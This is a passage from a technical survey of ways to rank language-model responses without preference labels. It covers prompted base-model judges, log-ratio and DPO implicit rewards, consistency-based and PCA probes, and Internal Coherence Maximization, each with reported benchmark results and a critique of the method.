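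Examples in the prompt can help show whether a model ranks responses poorly because of the question's format or because it hasn't found the right concept, since they leave its weights unchanged. One method in *Three Concrete Challenges* gives the model examples with randomly assigned labels, which show it what kind of question it faces and how to answer, but not which answers are right. If these examples raised accuracy well above the level with no examples, the format would have been the obstacle. Using correct labels in the same examples would then show how much more help the model needs to find the right concept.

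Another method in that paper puts the model's own predictions into the prompt as examples, uses the new prompt to label the data again, and repeats. Earlier work had found that this produces labels about as accurate as those from Internal Coherence Maximization, with much less computation. If a model can improve this way without being given correct labels or having its weights changed, it must already have contained the information it needed.

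Garg and colleagues also found that four models trained specifically for mathematics were worse at judging responses than a general instruction-tuned model. They suspect that training on long worked solutions made these models worse at giving a plain "Yes" or "No". But the authorship cue can skew scores on the mathematics pairs, so a low score on them is weak evidence either way.

When a question has a true or false answer, base models seem to fail more because they have trouble answering than because they lack the relevant concepts. The early Anthropic results suggest that the same may be true of helpfulness and harmlessness for a model with 52 billion parameters that is given solved examples. The evidence doesn't show which of these problems small base models have when they judge everyday chat responses.

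### Judges in 2026

Recent studies of LLM judges mostly use models that developers have already trained on preferences. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, for example, uses instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen as judges. This makes sense for studying the judges people use, but high accuracy from such models is weak evidence that pretraining alone produces a good judge.

*Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (2026) tests ways of improving two such judges, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It presents every pair in both orders and counts missing or unreadable answers as errors, so accuracy partly measures whether the judge can follow the answer format. The researchers used the labels on 1,822 of nearly 3,000 RewardBench pairs to select and calibrate their system, and kept the other 1,163 pairs for the test. Preference information therefore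 influenced the results twice, first when developers tuned the judges and again when the researchers decided how to use them.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* trains its judges directly on labels. Its fine-tuned Qwen3-8B judges agreed with a designated "gold-standard" judge on 90.0% and 94.8% of comparisons. These figures are far above most results for prompted base models, but they measure how well a model can learn to copy one judge. Human raters' labels would be harder to match because they are less consistent.

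Better judges may still miss qualities that nobody can describe in a prompt. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of how people had received them, such as votes, prizes and editors' decisions. They compared predictions based on written criteria and computer checks with those of a model trained directly on the texts and outcomes. The criteria and checks captured at least 85% of the measured preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but as little as 61% in other fields, with the largest gaps in creative writing and peer review. The researchers used the recorded preferences to find the criteria, so a prompt written without labels would probably capture less.

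## Ranking by the ratio of two probabilities

A model can fail as a prompted judge because it has trouble with the question, even if it could tell the two responses apart. A log-ratio score avoids this problem because it compares only how probable the same response is under two prompts or two models.

### What the subtraction removes

Suppose a prompt asks for a good response, and the model gives a 200-token response a log-probability of −240 and a 150-token response −180. Likelihood ranks the shorter response first by a margin of 60. Under a second prompt, which asks for a bad response, the log-probabilities are −243 and −179. Subtracting these from the first pair gives log-ratios of 3 and −1, so the longer response ranks first. Length and common wording affect the probabilities under both prompts almost equally, so the subtraction mostly cancels their effect.

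The log-ratio still includes differences unrelated to quality. If the first prompt also makes formal language more likely, adding 0.02 to the log-probability of each token in a formal response, a formal response of 200 tokens gains 4 points. This equals the gap between the two responses in the example. A log-ratio therefore works best when the two prompts or models differ in the quality of the responses they favor and in little else.

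The subtraction can also remove useful information. If both models favour correct arithmetic by the same amount, that preference cancels out of the score.

### One model under two prompts

The log-ratio that contains the least preference information uses one model and changes only the prompt. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, tested this on Llama 2. They put a short description in front of the assistant's reply. For harmlessness, the positive description was "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the negative one was "illegal, unethical, toxic response". If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two prompts and $q$ is the user's request, the score for a pair of responses is

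$$R(q,a_1,a_2) = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-,q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+,q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-,q)}.$$

A score above zero ranks $a_1$ first.

The Llama 2 models had no preference training, but the researchers had first tuned them on the example answers in the Alpaca dataset. OpenAI's DaVinci003 generated those answers and had been trained on human feedback, so a little preference information may have reached Llama 2 indirectly.

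The table shows how often each method agreed with human labels. The existing pairs come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of responses. For the other pairs, the model wrote one response under each of the two prompts. "Asked" means the researchers prompted the model to say which response was better.

| | Existing pairs | Pairs the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, asked | 52.2% | 56.8% |
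| Llama 2 7B, log-ratio | 51.0% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, asked | 53.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama 2 13B, log-ratio | 53.6% | 80.4% |
| Llama 2 70B, asked | 62.3% | 66.2% |

The log-ratio did little better than guessing on existing text, but on text the model had written, it beat even a prompted judge with 70 billion parameters.

However, the way the researchers made the second set of pairs favours the log-ratio. Text that a model writes under one prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under another, whatever the prompts are about. If $a_1$ comes from the positive prompt and $a_2$ from the negative one, the average score is

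$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_-) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_- \,\|\, \pi_+),$$

where $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$ are the model's distributions under the two prompts. Neither divergence can be negative. With prompts that asked for French and for Spanish, the same score would pick out the French response. Most of the scores that Liu and colleagues computed on such pairs were indeed above zero, so the log-ratio usually picked the response from the positive prompt. The 80% may therefore mainly show how often that prompt produced the less harmful response.

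Two further results suggest that the score also measures harm to some extent. On the prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 preferred the response from the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80% of those with scores above 30. In a second test, the model wrote both responses under the same prompt, so the score could not depend on which prompt had produced each one. GPT-4's preference for the higher-scoring response still grew with the score.

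Liu and colleagues explain the failure on existing text by an assumption behind their formula. In their example, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the reply so far is "That is". The next word "not" should be likelier under the positive prompt, and "good" under the negative one. They assume that the probability that a token $t$ improves the response is

$$\frac{\pi(t \mid p_+)}{\pi(t \mid p_+) + \pi(t \mid p_-)}.$$

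If "not" has a probability of 0.6 under the positive prompt and 0.2 under the negative one, this gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% chance corresponds to a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1, which is also the token's log-ratio. Summing the log-ratios of all the tokens gives the log-ratio for the whole response.

The assumption holds only if each token's log-ratio reflects just how harmful the token is. This is more plausible for a model's own responses, which tend to be similar in style, than for text from other writers, which also varies in slang, formality and layout. A prompt for toxic responses may make slang more likely, in which case the score would penalise harmless slang.

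Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported one better result on outside text in *Dr. SoW*, a paper mainly about comparing two models. They compared a single model's probabilities with and without a safety instruction. The log-ratio ranked 82.3% of RewardBench's safety pairs correctly, but only 50 to 58% of pairs in other subjects. They tested both a model tuned only on demonstrations and one trained with DPO, but do not say which produced these figures.

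The instruction was to refuse harmful requests politely but firmly, and a refusal is the right response in 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs. The model could therefore score well by matching responses to a description of a refusal, which is probably easier than judging harm. The low scores on other subjects also suggest that the prompt led the model to favor one quality rather than good responses in general. Whoever writes the prompt chooses that quality, and this choice is itself a small amount of preference information.

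Liu and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on pairs of responses it had written, using the score to set how strongly each pair counted. GPT-4 preferred this model to one trained by RLHF on human labels in 40% of comparisons, and preferred the RLHF model in 38%. Most of this success probably came from the contrasting prompts. The full method beat a version without the score by 30% to 17%, with 53% ties, but beat a version that wrote both responses under the same prompt by 53% to 24%.

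### A stronger model against a weaker one

A log-ratio can also compare two existing models. Xu and colleagues ranked responses by

$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) - \log \pi_W(y \mid x),$$

where $S$ is the stronger model, meaning the one that better matches what people want from an assistant, and $W$ is the weaker one. They measured this with ArenaHard, a test in which a judge model compares answers to difficult user requests. Across 221 pairs of models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families, a larger gap in ArenaHard scores went with a higher RewardBench score. When the gap was near zero, accuracy was close to 50%. The researchers call this the "Strong-over-Weak Hypothesis".

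The number of pairs makes the correlation look better supported than it is. The 121 Mistral pairs and 100 Llama pairs are the squares of 11 and 10, the numbers of models listed for the two families, so they appear to include every combination in both orders, as well as each model paired with itself. Swapping the two models reverses every ranking, so a pair that scores 75% in one order scores 25% in the other, and the sign of the ArenaHard gap reverses too. Each of the 100 distinct combinations of different models then contributes two mirrored points, which strengthens the correlation without adding evidence.

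Of the 100 distinct combinations, 98 include at least one preference-trained model and so contain preference information. Each family had two models without preference training, the base model and a version tuned on demonstrations. The others had gone through DPO or a related method, except Meta's official Llama 3 8B Instruct, which the paper lists as trained by reinforcement learning. Preference training usually raised a model's ArenaHard score, so a wider gap between the two models' scores generally meant that the ratio contained more of the effect of that training.

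Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest ArenaHard score in its family, but its ratios were less accurate than the hypothesis would predict. Xu and colleagues suggest that its high score came from heavier training on demonstrations rather than from closer agreement with human preferences. If so, a ratio's accuracy depends on what the stronger model learned as well as how much stronger it is.

Their best-known result uses another pair, Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B. Nous Research made the first by training the second with DPO, so the ratio between them is an ordinary DPO implicit reward. The table gives RewardBench scores for this ratio and for two others that use the Mistral 7B base model. "Demonstration-tuned" refers to OpenHermes.

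| Ratio | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-tuned over base | 79.6% | 65.6% | 52.8% | 70.0% | 67.0% |
| DPO over base | 89.9% | 65.6% | 62.8% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| DPO over demonstration-tuned | 92.2% | 60.5% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 77.2% |
| The same, with subject instructions | 93.9% | 56.8% | 91.0% | 88.0% | 82.6% |

The first row is the only one in which neither model had preference training. Its average of 67.0% is well above chance but may partly reflect the source of the demonstrations. GPT-4, which had learned from human feedback, wrote most of OpenHermes's training examples. In 100 of RewardBench's 358 ordinary chat pairs, the better response came from GPT-4 Turbo and the worse one from a small Alpaca model. Training on GPT-4's text would make similar text more probable, so the ratio could favour the better responses in those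 pairs because of their style. Authorship could also affect the reasoning score, because people wrote all the correct solutions in the mathematics pairs. The ratio was close to chance on safety, where neither cue is as useful.

The second row is the sum of the scores behind the first and third:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}}{\pi_{\text{demo}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{demo}}}{\pi_{\text{base}}}.$$

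On safety, the DPO step alone scored 82.4%. Using the base model as the reference, which adds the change from demonstration tuning, reduced this to 62.8%, apparently because that change was large and had little to do with safety. This result conflicts with the advice to choose the widest gap, since the base model is the weaker of the two possible references. However, Xu and colleagues got consistently better results with the base model as the reference in a separate experiment on models that had gone through several rounds of DPO. The best reference evidently depends on what else changed between the two models.

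### How instructions raised the score to 82.6%

For the last row, Xu and colleagues put instructions before the request when computing the probabilities under both models. Another language model first sorted each request into chat, safety or reasoning. The safety and reasoning instructions each included an example of a good response and a bad one. Chat requests got no extra instructions because the plain ratio had worked best on them.

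These steps allow label information to affect the score. The method includes examples of good and bad responses, and the researchers made some of their choices after seeing RewardBench results. For instance, they tried five safety guidelines and dropped the fifth because adding it lowered the score. The 82.6% therefore reflects both DPO's preference training and choices based on the benchmark.

Much of the gain may have little to do with the content of the instructions. Adding only the sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant" raised the average from 77.2% to 80.1%, more than half of the total improvement. The reasoning score rose from 73.8% to 87.8%, although the sentence gives no guidance about mathematics or code. The sentence may have made the request look more like the conversations the models were trained on.

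The ratio also ranked responses far better than the DPO model did when prompted to judge them. With the same set of instructions, the model's accuracy averaged 50.0% and was within three points of chance on every subject. The change in its probabilities during DPO contained information about which response was better that did not appear in its answers.

Xu and colleagues then used several ratios to choose training data for Llama 3 8B Instruct. For each prompt they sampled 32 responses and treated the one with the highest score as preferred. The table shows the trained models' win rates on ArenaHard and their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. ArmoRM is a leading trained reward model.

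| Source of the preferences | ArenaHard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.3% | 22.9% |
| Demonstration-tuned over base | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| The same, with subject instructions | 30.4% | 27.5% |
| DPO over demonstration-tuned | 34.6% | 39.9% |
| The same, with subject instructions | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| ArmoRM | 30.6% | 55.2% |

Without instructions, the ratio with no preference training gave almost no improvement, although it scored 67.0% on RewardBench. Many of the pairs it ranked correctly there contained responses from different authors. Here one model wrote all 32 responses, so a method that mainly recognised authors would have had little basis for ranking them. Instructions helped considerably, but they also added examples of good and bad responses.

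### How accurate DPO rewards are

A DPO-trained model and its reference differ only because of training on preference labels, so the ratio of their probabilities contains label information by design. Lambert and colleagues scored many such models on RewardBench by the log of this ratio. This method requires the reference model, which developers don't always release.

The reported average includes older sets of human preferences at half weight. On this measure, StableLM 2 12B Chat scored 77.4% and the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 scored 76.1%, against 89.0% for ArmoRM. The gap was wider on the older sets alone, which contain Anthropic's helpfulness labels, Reddit votes and judgments of summaries. There the two DPO models scored 48.4% and 52.8%, while most of the top trained reward models scored between 71% and 75%. Some of those reward models may have trained on data from the same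 collections, which would give them an advantage. Tulu 2 ranked 97.5% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly, so its log-ratio could distinguish responses that differed greatly in quality, but it did little better than chance at predicting people's choices in the older sets.

Without the reference model, responses are ranked only by the tuned model's likelihood, which did little better than chance at best in Chen and colleagues' tests on AlpacaFarm. Those tests used different models and data, so they don't show exactly how much the reference adds. The choice of reference also matters. In the Mistral ratios, replacing DPO's own starting point with the base model as the reference lowered accuracy on safety by almost 20 points.

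*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares two kinds of reward. The *explicit* reward comes from an ordinary reward model, and the *implicit* reward is the log-ratio after DPO. The researchers trained both on the same preference labels, starting from the same instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

On new examples from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments, so neither had an advantage. In three further settings, the researchers trained on one of three datasets and tested on five others, and the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Two more settings each changed only one thing. In one, the prompts were of the same kind but different models wrote the responses. In the other, the researchers trained on summaries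 of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. Across these five settings, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower than the explicit model's on average and at most 7% lower.

A small loss of accuracy can matter when developers use a reward repeatedly to train a model. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with DPO, then trained it for two more rounds on its own new responses, labeled with either the explicit or the implicit reward. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

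### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* traces the difference to how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward model condenses the prompt and response into a list of numbers $h_{x,y}$, called a hidden representation, and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. The analysis assumes that these representations stay fixed. After a training step on a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, the score of a new response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

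$$\Delta r(\bar x, \bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $g$ is positive and largest when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets measure how well the two lists of numbers align. A new response gains if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's, even if it shares no words with the winner.

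DPO instead changes the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a model answers a question with one word, and DPO trains it to prefer "Yes" to "No". If the model's representations stay fixed, training raises the raw score of "Yes", lowers that of "No", and leaves those of other words unchanged. The table shows the effect of raising the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowering that of "No" by 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
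|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Nope | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

"Sure" means the same as "Yes", but its reward has fallen. "Sure" and "Nope" have the same log-ratio, because their probabilities shrank by the same factor as the probability of "Yes" rose. The paper proves that, for one-token responses, the implicit reward is equal for any two tokens that did not appear in the training responses, however long training continues. Such a tie counts as 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can rank these pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

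With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than tie. Its change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. When the training token is in the winner, the pair's coefficient is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they don't, minus each token's probability in the other's position, plus a measure of the overlap between the two next-token distributions. If the model gives "Yes" and "Sure" 40% each and a third word 20% in both positions, the overlap is 0.36 (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²). The coefficient is then 0.56 for "Yes" and "Yes", but −0.44 for "Yes" and "Sure". Training on "Yes" can therefore lower the reward of a response that says "Sure" if the two contexts have similar representations.

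The researchers tested this with prompts that asked whether a model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained explicit and implicit rewards to prefer agreement. Two of the four models were base models. Both kinds of reward ranked every pair of the original responses correctly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. A score so far below 50% means that training had usually made the implicit rewards prefer the reworded responses that disagreed.

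Results with ordinary preference data were less extreme. The paper's next experiments used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives their average accuracy after training on either UltraFeedback, a set of general chat preferences, or RewardMATH. The reworded UltraFeedback responses include translations into French and Spanish.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
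|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded UltraFeedback pairs | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Reliance on wording is consistent with the results on reworded chat responses and on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover a familiar subject in different words. It may also explain the gap of more than ten points on new UltraFeedback pairs, since their wording also differs from that of the training responses. Lin and colleagues found no such gap on familiar data, but they used different models and training settings.

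The explanation doesn't account for the third row, where the implicit reward was ten points more accurate on mathematics and code after training on chat. The paper doesn't identify the cause. That test includes RewardBench's mathematics pairs, in which the correct response can be identified by who wrote it, so the advantage may not come from better judgment of mathematics.

Some researchers had also suggested that implicit rewards are weaker because DPO trains a model to produce good responses as well as rank them, and producing a good response is often harder than recognising one. The paper tests this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. After training, the implicit reward distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0%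 for the explicit reward, even though the DPO model could not produce a single correct route.

A theorem in the paper explains why this is possible. A model can give every correct response a reward at least $\delta$ higher than any incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta$ is 5, that factor is about 150, so correct responses that started with a total probability of one in a billion would still almost never appear.

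The researchers also trained implicit rewards without a reference model, and explicit rewards that used the representation at every token instead of only the last. Neither change explained the gap.

### What a DPO reward shows about the model before DPO

Recent results also raise doubts about using DPO rewards to judge how well a response suits a particular request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 cases, each with four responses in different styles and, for each response, a request that it fits better than the others do. In one case, all four responses define armed robbery. The short formal definition suits a lawyer drafting documents, while the long casual one suits someone preparing a talk for teenagers.

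An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of these pairs correctly by its implicit reward. A Tulu 3 reward model with the same underlying model scored 62.7%. The best of the 24 set-ups tested, the trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 70.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had no training as a reward model, but it scored 66.8% when prompted to act as a yes-or-no judge and 61.3% with the endogenous reward.

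Subtracting the reference model's log-probability may have hurt the DPO reward on this test. A model tuned on demonstrations should already assign a higher probability to a formal definition after a request from a lawyer. If DPO leaves that tendency unchanged, it cancels out of the ratio. The endogenous reward doesn't subtract a second model's log-probability, so it keeps this information. Its higher score fits this explanation, but that score came from a different model.

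The same cancellation limits what we can learn about a starting model from its DPO reward. Before DPO begins, the tuned model and the reference are identical, so the log-ratio is zero for every response and can't be used to rank them. After training, the log-ratio measures what the labels changed. High accuracy doesn't show that the starting model already had the relevant concept, because the labels may have taught it, and low accuracy doesn't show that the concept was missing. In the agreement experiment, rewards trained from the same starting models scored about 2% or 100% on the reworded responses, depending only on how the researchers computed the reward.

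How a DPO reward generalises is better evidence. If a model trained only on chat preferences ranks programs correctly, the labels can't have taught it what correct code looks like, so something in the starting model must have connected chat preferences with correct code. But researchers would first have to rule out cues such as authorship, and if the model ranked programs incorrectly, the cause could still be DPO's dependence on wording.

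The hidden representations in the agreement experiment provide more direct evidence. The researchers found the direction that best separated the original agreeing responses from the disagreeing ones, and checked whether it also separated the reworded versions. It ranked all the reworded pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models. The labels covered only eight responses, so most of what linked them to other wordings must have come from pretraining. This supports the selection account for a quality as simple as agreement. It is harder to determine whether base models represent the overall quality of an answer in a similar way, and a DPO reward is not enough to show this.

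## Training a judge without preference labels

In the agreement experiment, a direction in base models' hidden representations separated answers that agreed from answers that disagreed, but the researchers needed labels to find it. If a base model also represents which of two responses is better, researchers may be able to train a judge on that representation without labels. They would need another signal to identify it among the model's many representations.

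### Logical consistency as the signal

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed that logic could provide this signal. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No", and recorded a language model's hidden representation of the last token of each. They then subtracted the average "Yes" representation from each "Yes" representation, and did the same for the "No" texts, so that the answer word no longer separated the two groups.

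Next, they trained a *probe*, which is a small classifier that works on a model's hidden representations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation and converts it into a probability that the text is true. If it gives the "Yes" text a probability of $p^+$ and the "No" text $p^-$, training minimises a loss of

$$\big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+,\,p^-)^2,$$

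averaged over the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would accept a probe that always answers 0.5, so the second term penalises a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of $p^+$ and $1-p^-$, or 0.85 for the first pair of numbers.

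Averaged over ten datasets and five language models, the CCS probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The same models scored 67.2% when asked directly, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Those questions cut one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

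The loss stays the same if a probe swaps all its answers, so a probe that gets every answer wrong does as well as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy with and without the swap and reported the higher figure. This leaks a little label information and means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could show without labels whether the answers are swapped, presumably because "A and B" can't be true more often than A.

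### Many features are consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features besides truth minimise this loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, and a weighted sum of a model's representations may be unable to count letters. In practice, the feature a probe learns depends on which features are most prominent in the representations.

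Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that the most prominent feature can be irrelevant. They used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random after each review. CCS and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead detected the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the researchers added to each prompt a randomly chosen opinion, positive or negative, from a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. They note that a probe could also have done this by checking whether the same word appeared twice.

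CCS's predictions also agreed with those of principal component analysis (PCA) more often than the two methods' accuracies would explain. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using logic. CCS therefore probably succeeded mostly because of the contrasting texts, which made truth a prominent difference, rather than because of its consistency loss. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods with stricter consistency checks to have the same weakness. A model that predicts text well needs to represent what many kinds of people believe, and a person's false beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

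*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to fix this by grouping similar texts and subtracting averages within each group, which would remove the effect of "Banana" and "Shed" if the groups formed around those words. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* applies this method to some of its own tests and still concludes that current methods fail when a more prominent feature competes with truth.

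### Probes for preference

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to comparisons of texts. They showed a model two texts, asked a question such as which was more coherent, and completed the answer once with "1" and once with "2". The difference between the model's representations of the two versions should reflect which text it favours. They then used PCA, which requires no labels, to find the main direction of variation in these differences.

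Maiya and colleagues tested four families of models, ranging from 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, on three datasets about the quality of summaries and stories, and three about common sense. For every model except the smallest, the PCA probe agreed with human judgments better than the same model's prompted judgment did, even though the prompted judgment was averaged over both orders. Within a family, the probe on a small model almost always beat the prompted judgment of a much larger one. A probe trained on human labels did better still, especially on text quality. They attribute the larger gain on text quality to its subjectivity, since a probe can learn from labels what particular raters look for.

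These results show that a prompted judgment can leave out information about quality that the model represents. They don't show where that information came from. All the models had gone through instruction tuning or similar training, usually with preference labels, which may have made "better" the main direction of variation. CCS did poorly on base models. On the Alpaca comparisons it reached only 53.0%, even though Wen and colleagues used labels to choose both the layer and the direction.

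### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues got better results on the same comparisons with their method, *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM). A base model labels a dataset, a search adjusts the labels until they are consistent with one another, and the researchers then train the model on the adjusted labels. As in their tests of prompted judgment, each example contains a claim to label as true or false.

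The score for a set of labels $D$ depends mainly on *mutual predictability*, which measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each example $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the rest of the set goes into the prompt as solved examples. The log-probabilities of the labels are then added up:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \text{ without } (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

The full score subtracts a count of contradictions, $I(D)$:

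$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D).$$

Two labels contradict each other if response A is better than response B under one label and worse under the other. In mathematics, two labels contradict each other if they mark different final answers to the same problem as correct.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements that score highly when labeled false, true, false, true. The same labels fit "2 + 2 = 5", "2 + 2 = 4", "3 + 3 = 7" and "3 + 3 = 6". Labeling all four true creates contradictions. Two different answers can both be wrong, so labeling all four false is consistent, but a model that has learned arithmetic should give "false" a low probability as the label for a correct sum. Reversing the right labels also avoids contradictions, but it conflicts with the ordinary meanings of "true" and "false". Because the model has learned those meanings, ICM, unlike CCS, does not need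 labels to determine which answer means "true" and which means "false".

Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM builds up the set gradually. It begins with eight examples and gives them random labels. Base models judge poorly with no examples at all, but starting with random labels for the whole dataset often trapped the search among bad labellings. ICM then repeats four steps:

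1. Pick an example, with priority for unlabelled ones that have a logical connection to examples already in the set.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more probable in light of the current set.
3. Repair any contradictions by trying the consistent combinations of labels and choosing the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

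This procedure resembles simulated annealing, in which a search gradually becomes less likely to accept changes that lower the score. The number $T$ starts at 10 and falls to about 1.1 after 2,500 steps. With $\alpha = 50$, the researchers' starting value, a new label that the model predicts with 90% confidence lowers the score by 5.3 points unless it makes other labels easier to predict. The search would keep such a label 59% of the time at the start, but 1% after 2,500 steps. When the search rejected too many labels, the researchers lowered $\alpha$ to 20 or 30.

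The repair step is necessary because the penalty for contradictions is small. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, which lowers the score by 2 points, about as much as a 4% fall in the probability of a single label. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions. On Alpaca, without the consistency requirement, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

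### How accurate the judges were

The table compares judges that Wen and colleagues trained on labels from different sources. They used the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B for mathematics and Llama 3.1 70B for the other two datasets. The CCS row shows the accuracy of the probe itself.

| Source of the labels | School mathematics | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, or human labels for Alpaca | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
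| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| None (CCS) | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |

Alpaca is the only one of the three that concerns preferences. ICM beat human labels there by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test examples. The human training labels were also fairly noisy, since one person had labelled each pair, whereas the test labels were the majority verdict of four people, so it is safer to conclude that ICM matched a modest set of human labels than that it beat human judgment. GPT-4o did no better as a source of labels, although OpenAI had trained it on human feedback.

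Wen and colleagues also tried to replace the human labels behind a commercial chatbot. They used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to label 6,000 response pairs from the company's preference data by asking which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on these labels then labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train a final reward model. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels.

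The researchers then used each reward model to train a chatbot from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The chatbot trained without human labels won 60% of its comparisons with the other. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the responses, so the 60% measures agreement with that model rather than with users. The released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of its comparisons with the chatbot trained on human labels, so both chatbots were far from a finished product.

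In a further experiment, reward models trained on ICM's labels for 5,000 pairs averaged 69% on RewardBench when they started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79% when they started from a stronger base model, Claude 4 Sonnet. With Haiku, ICM's labels worked slightly better than production-quality human labels for the same pairs, but with Sonnet the human labels did better on average. Their advantage with Sonnet was clearest on the harder chat pairs and on a "debiased" version of the mathematics pairs. On the debiased pairs, most of the reward models were close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

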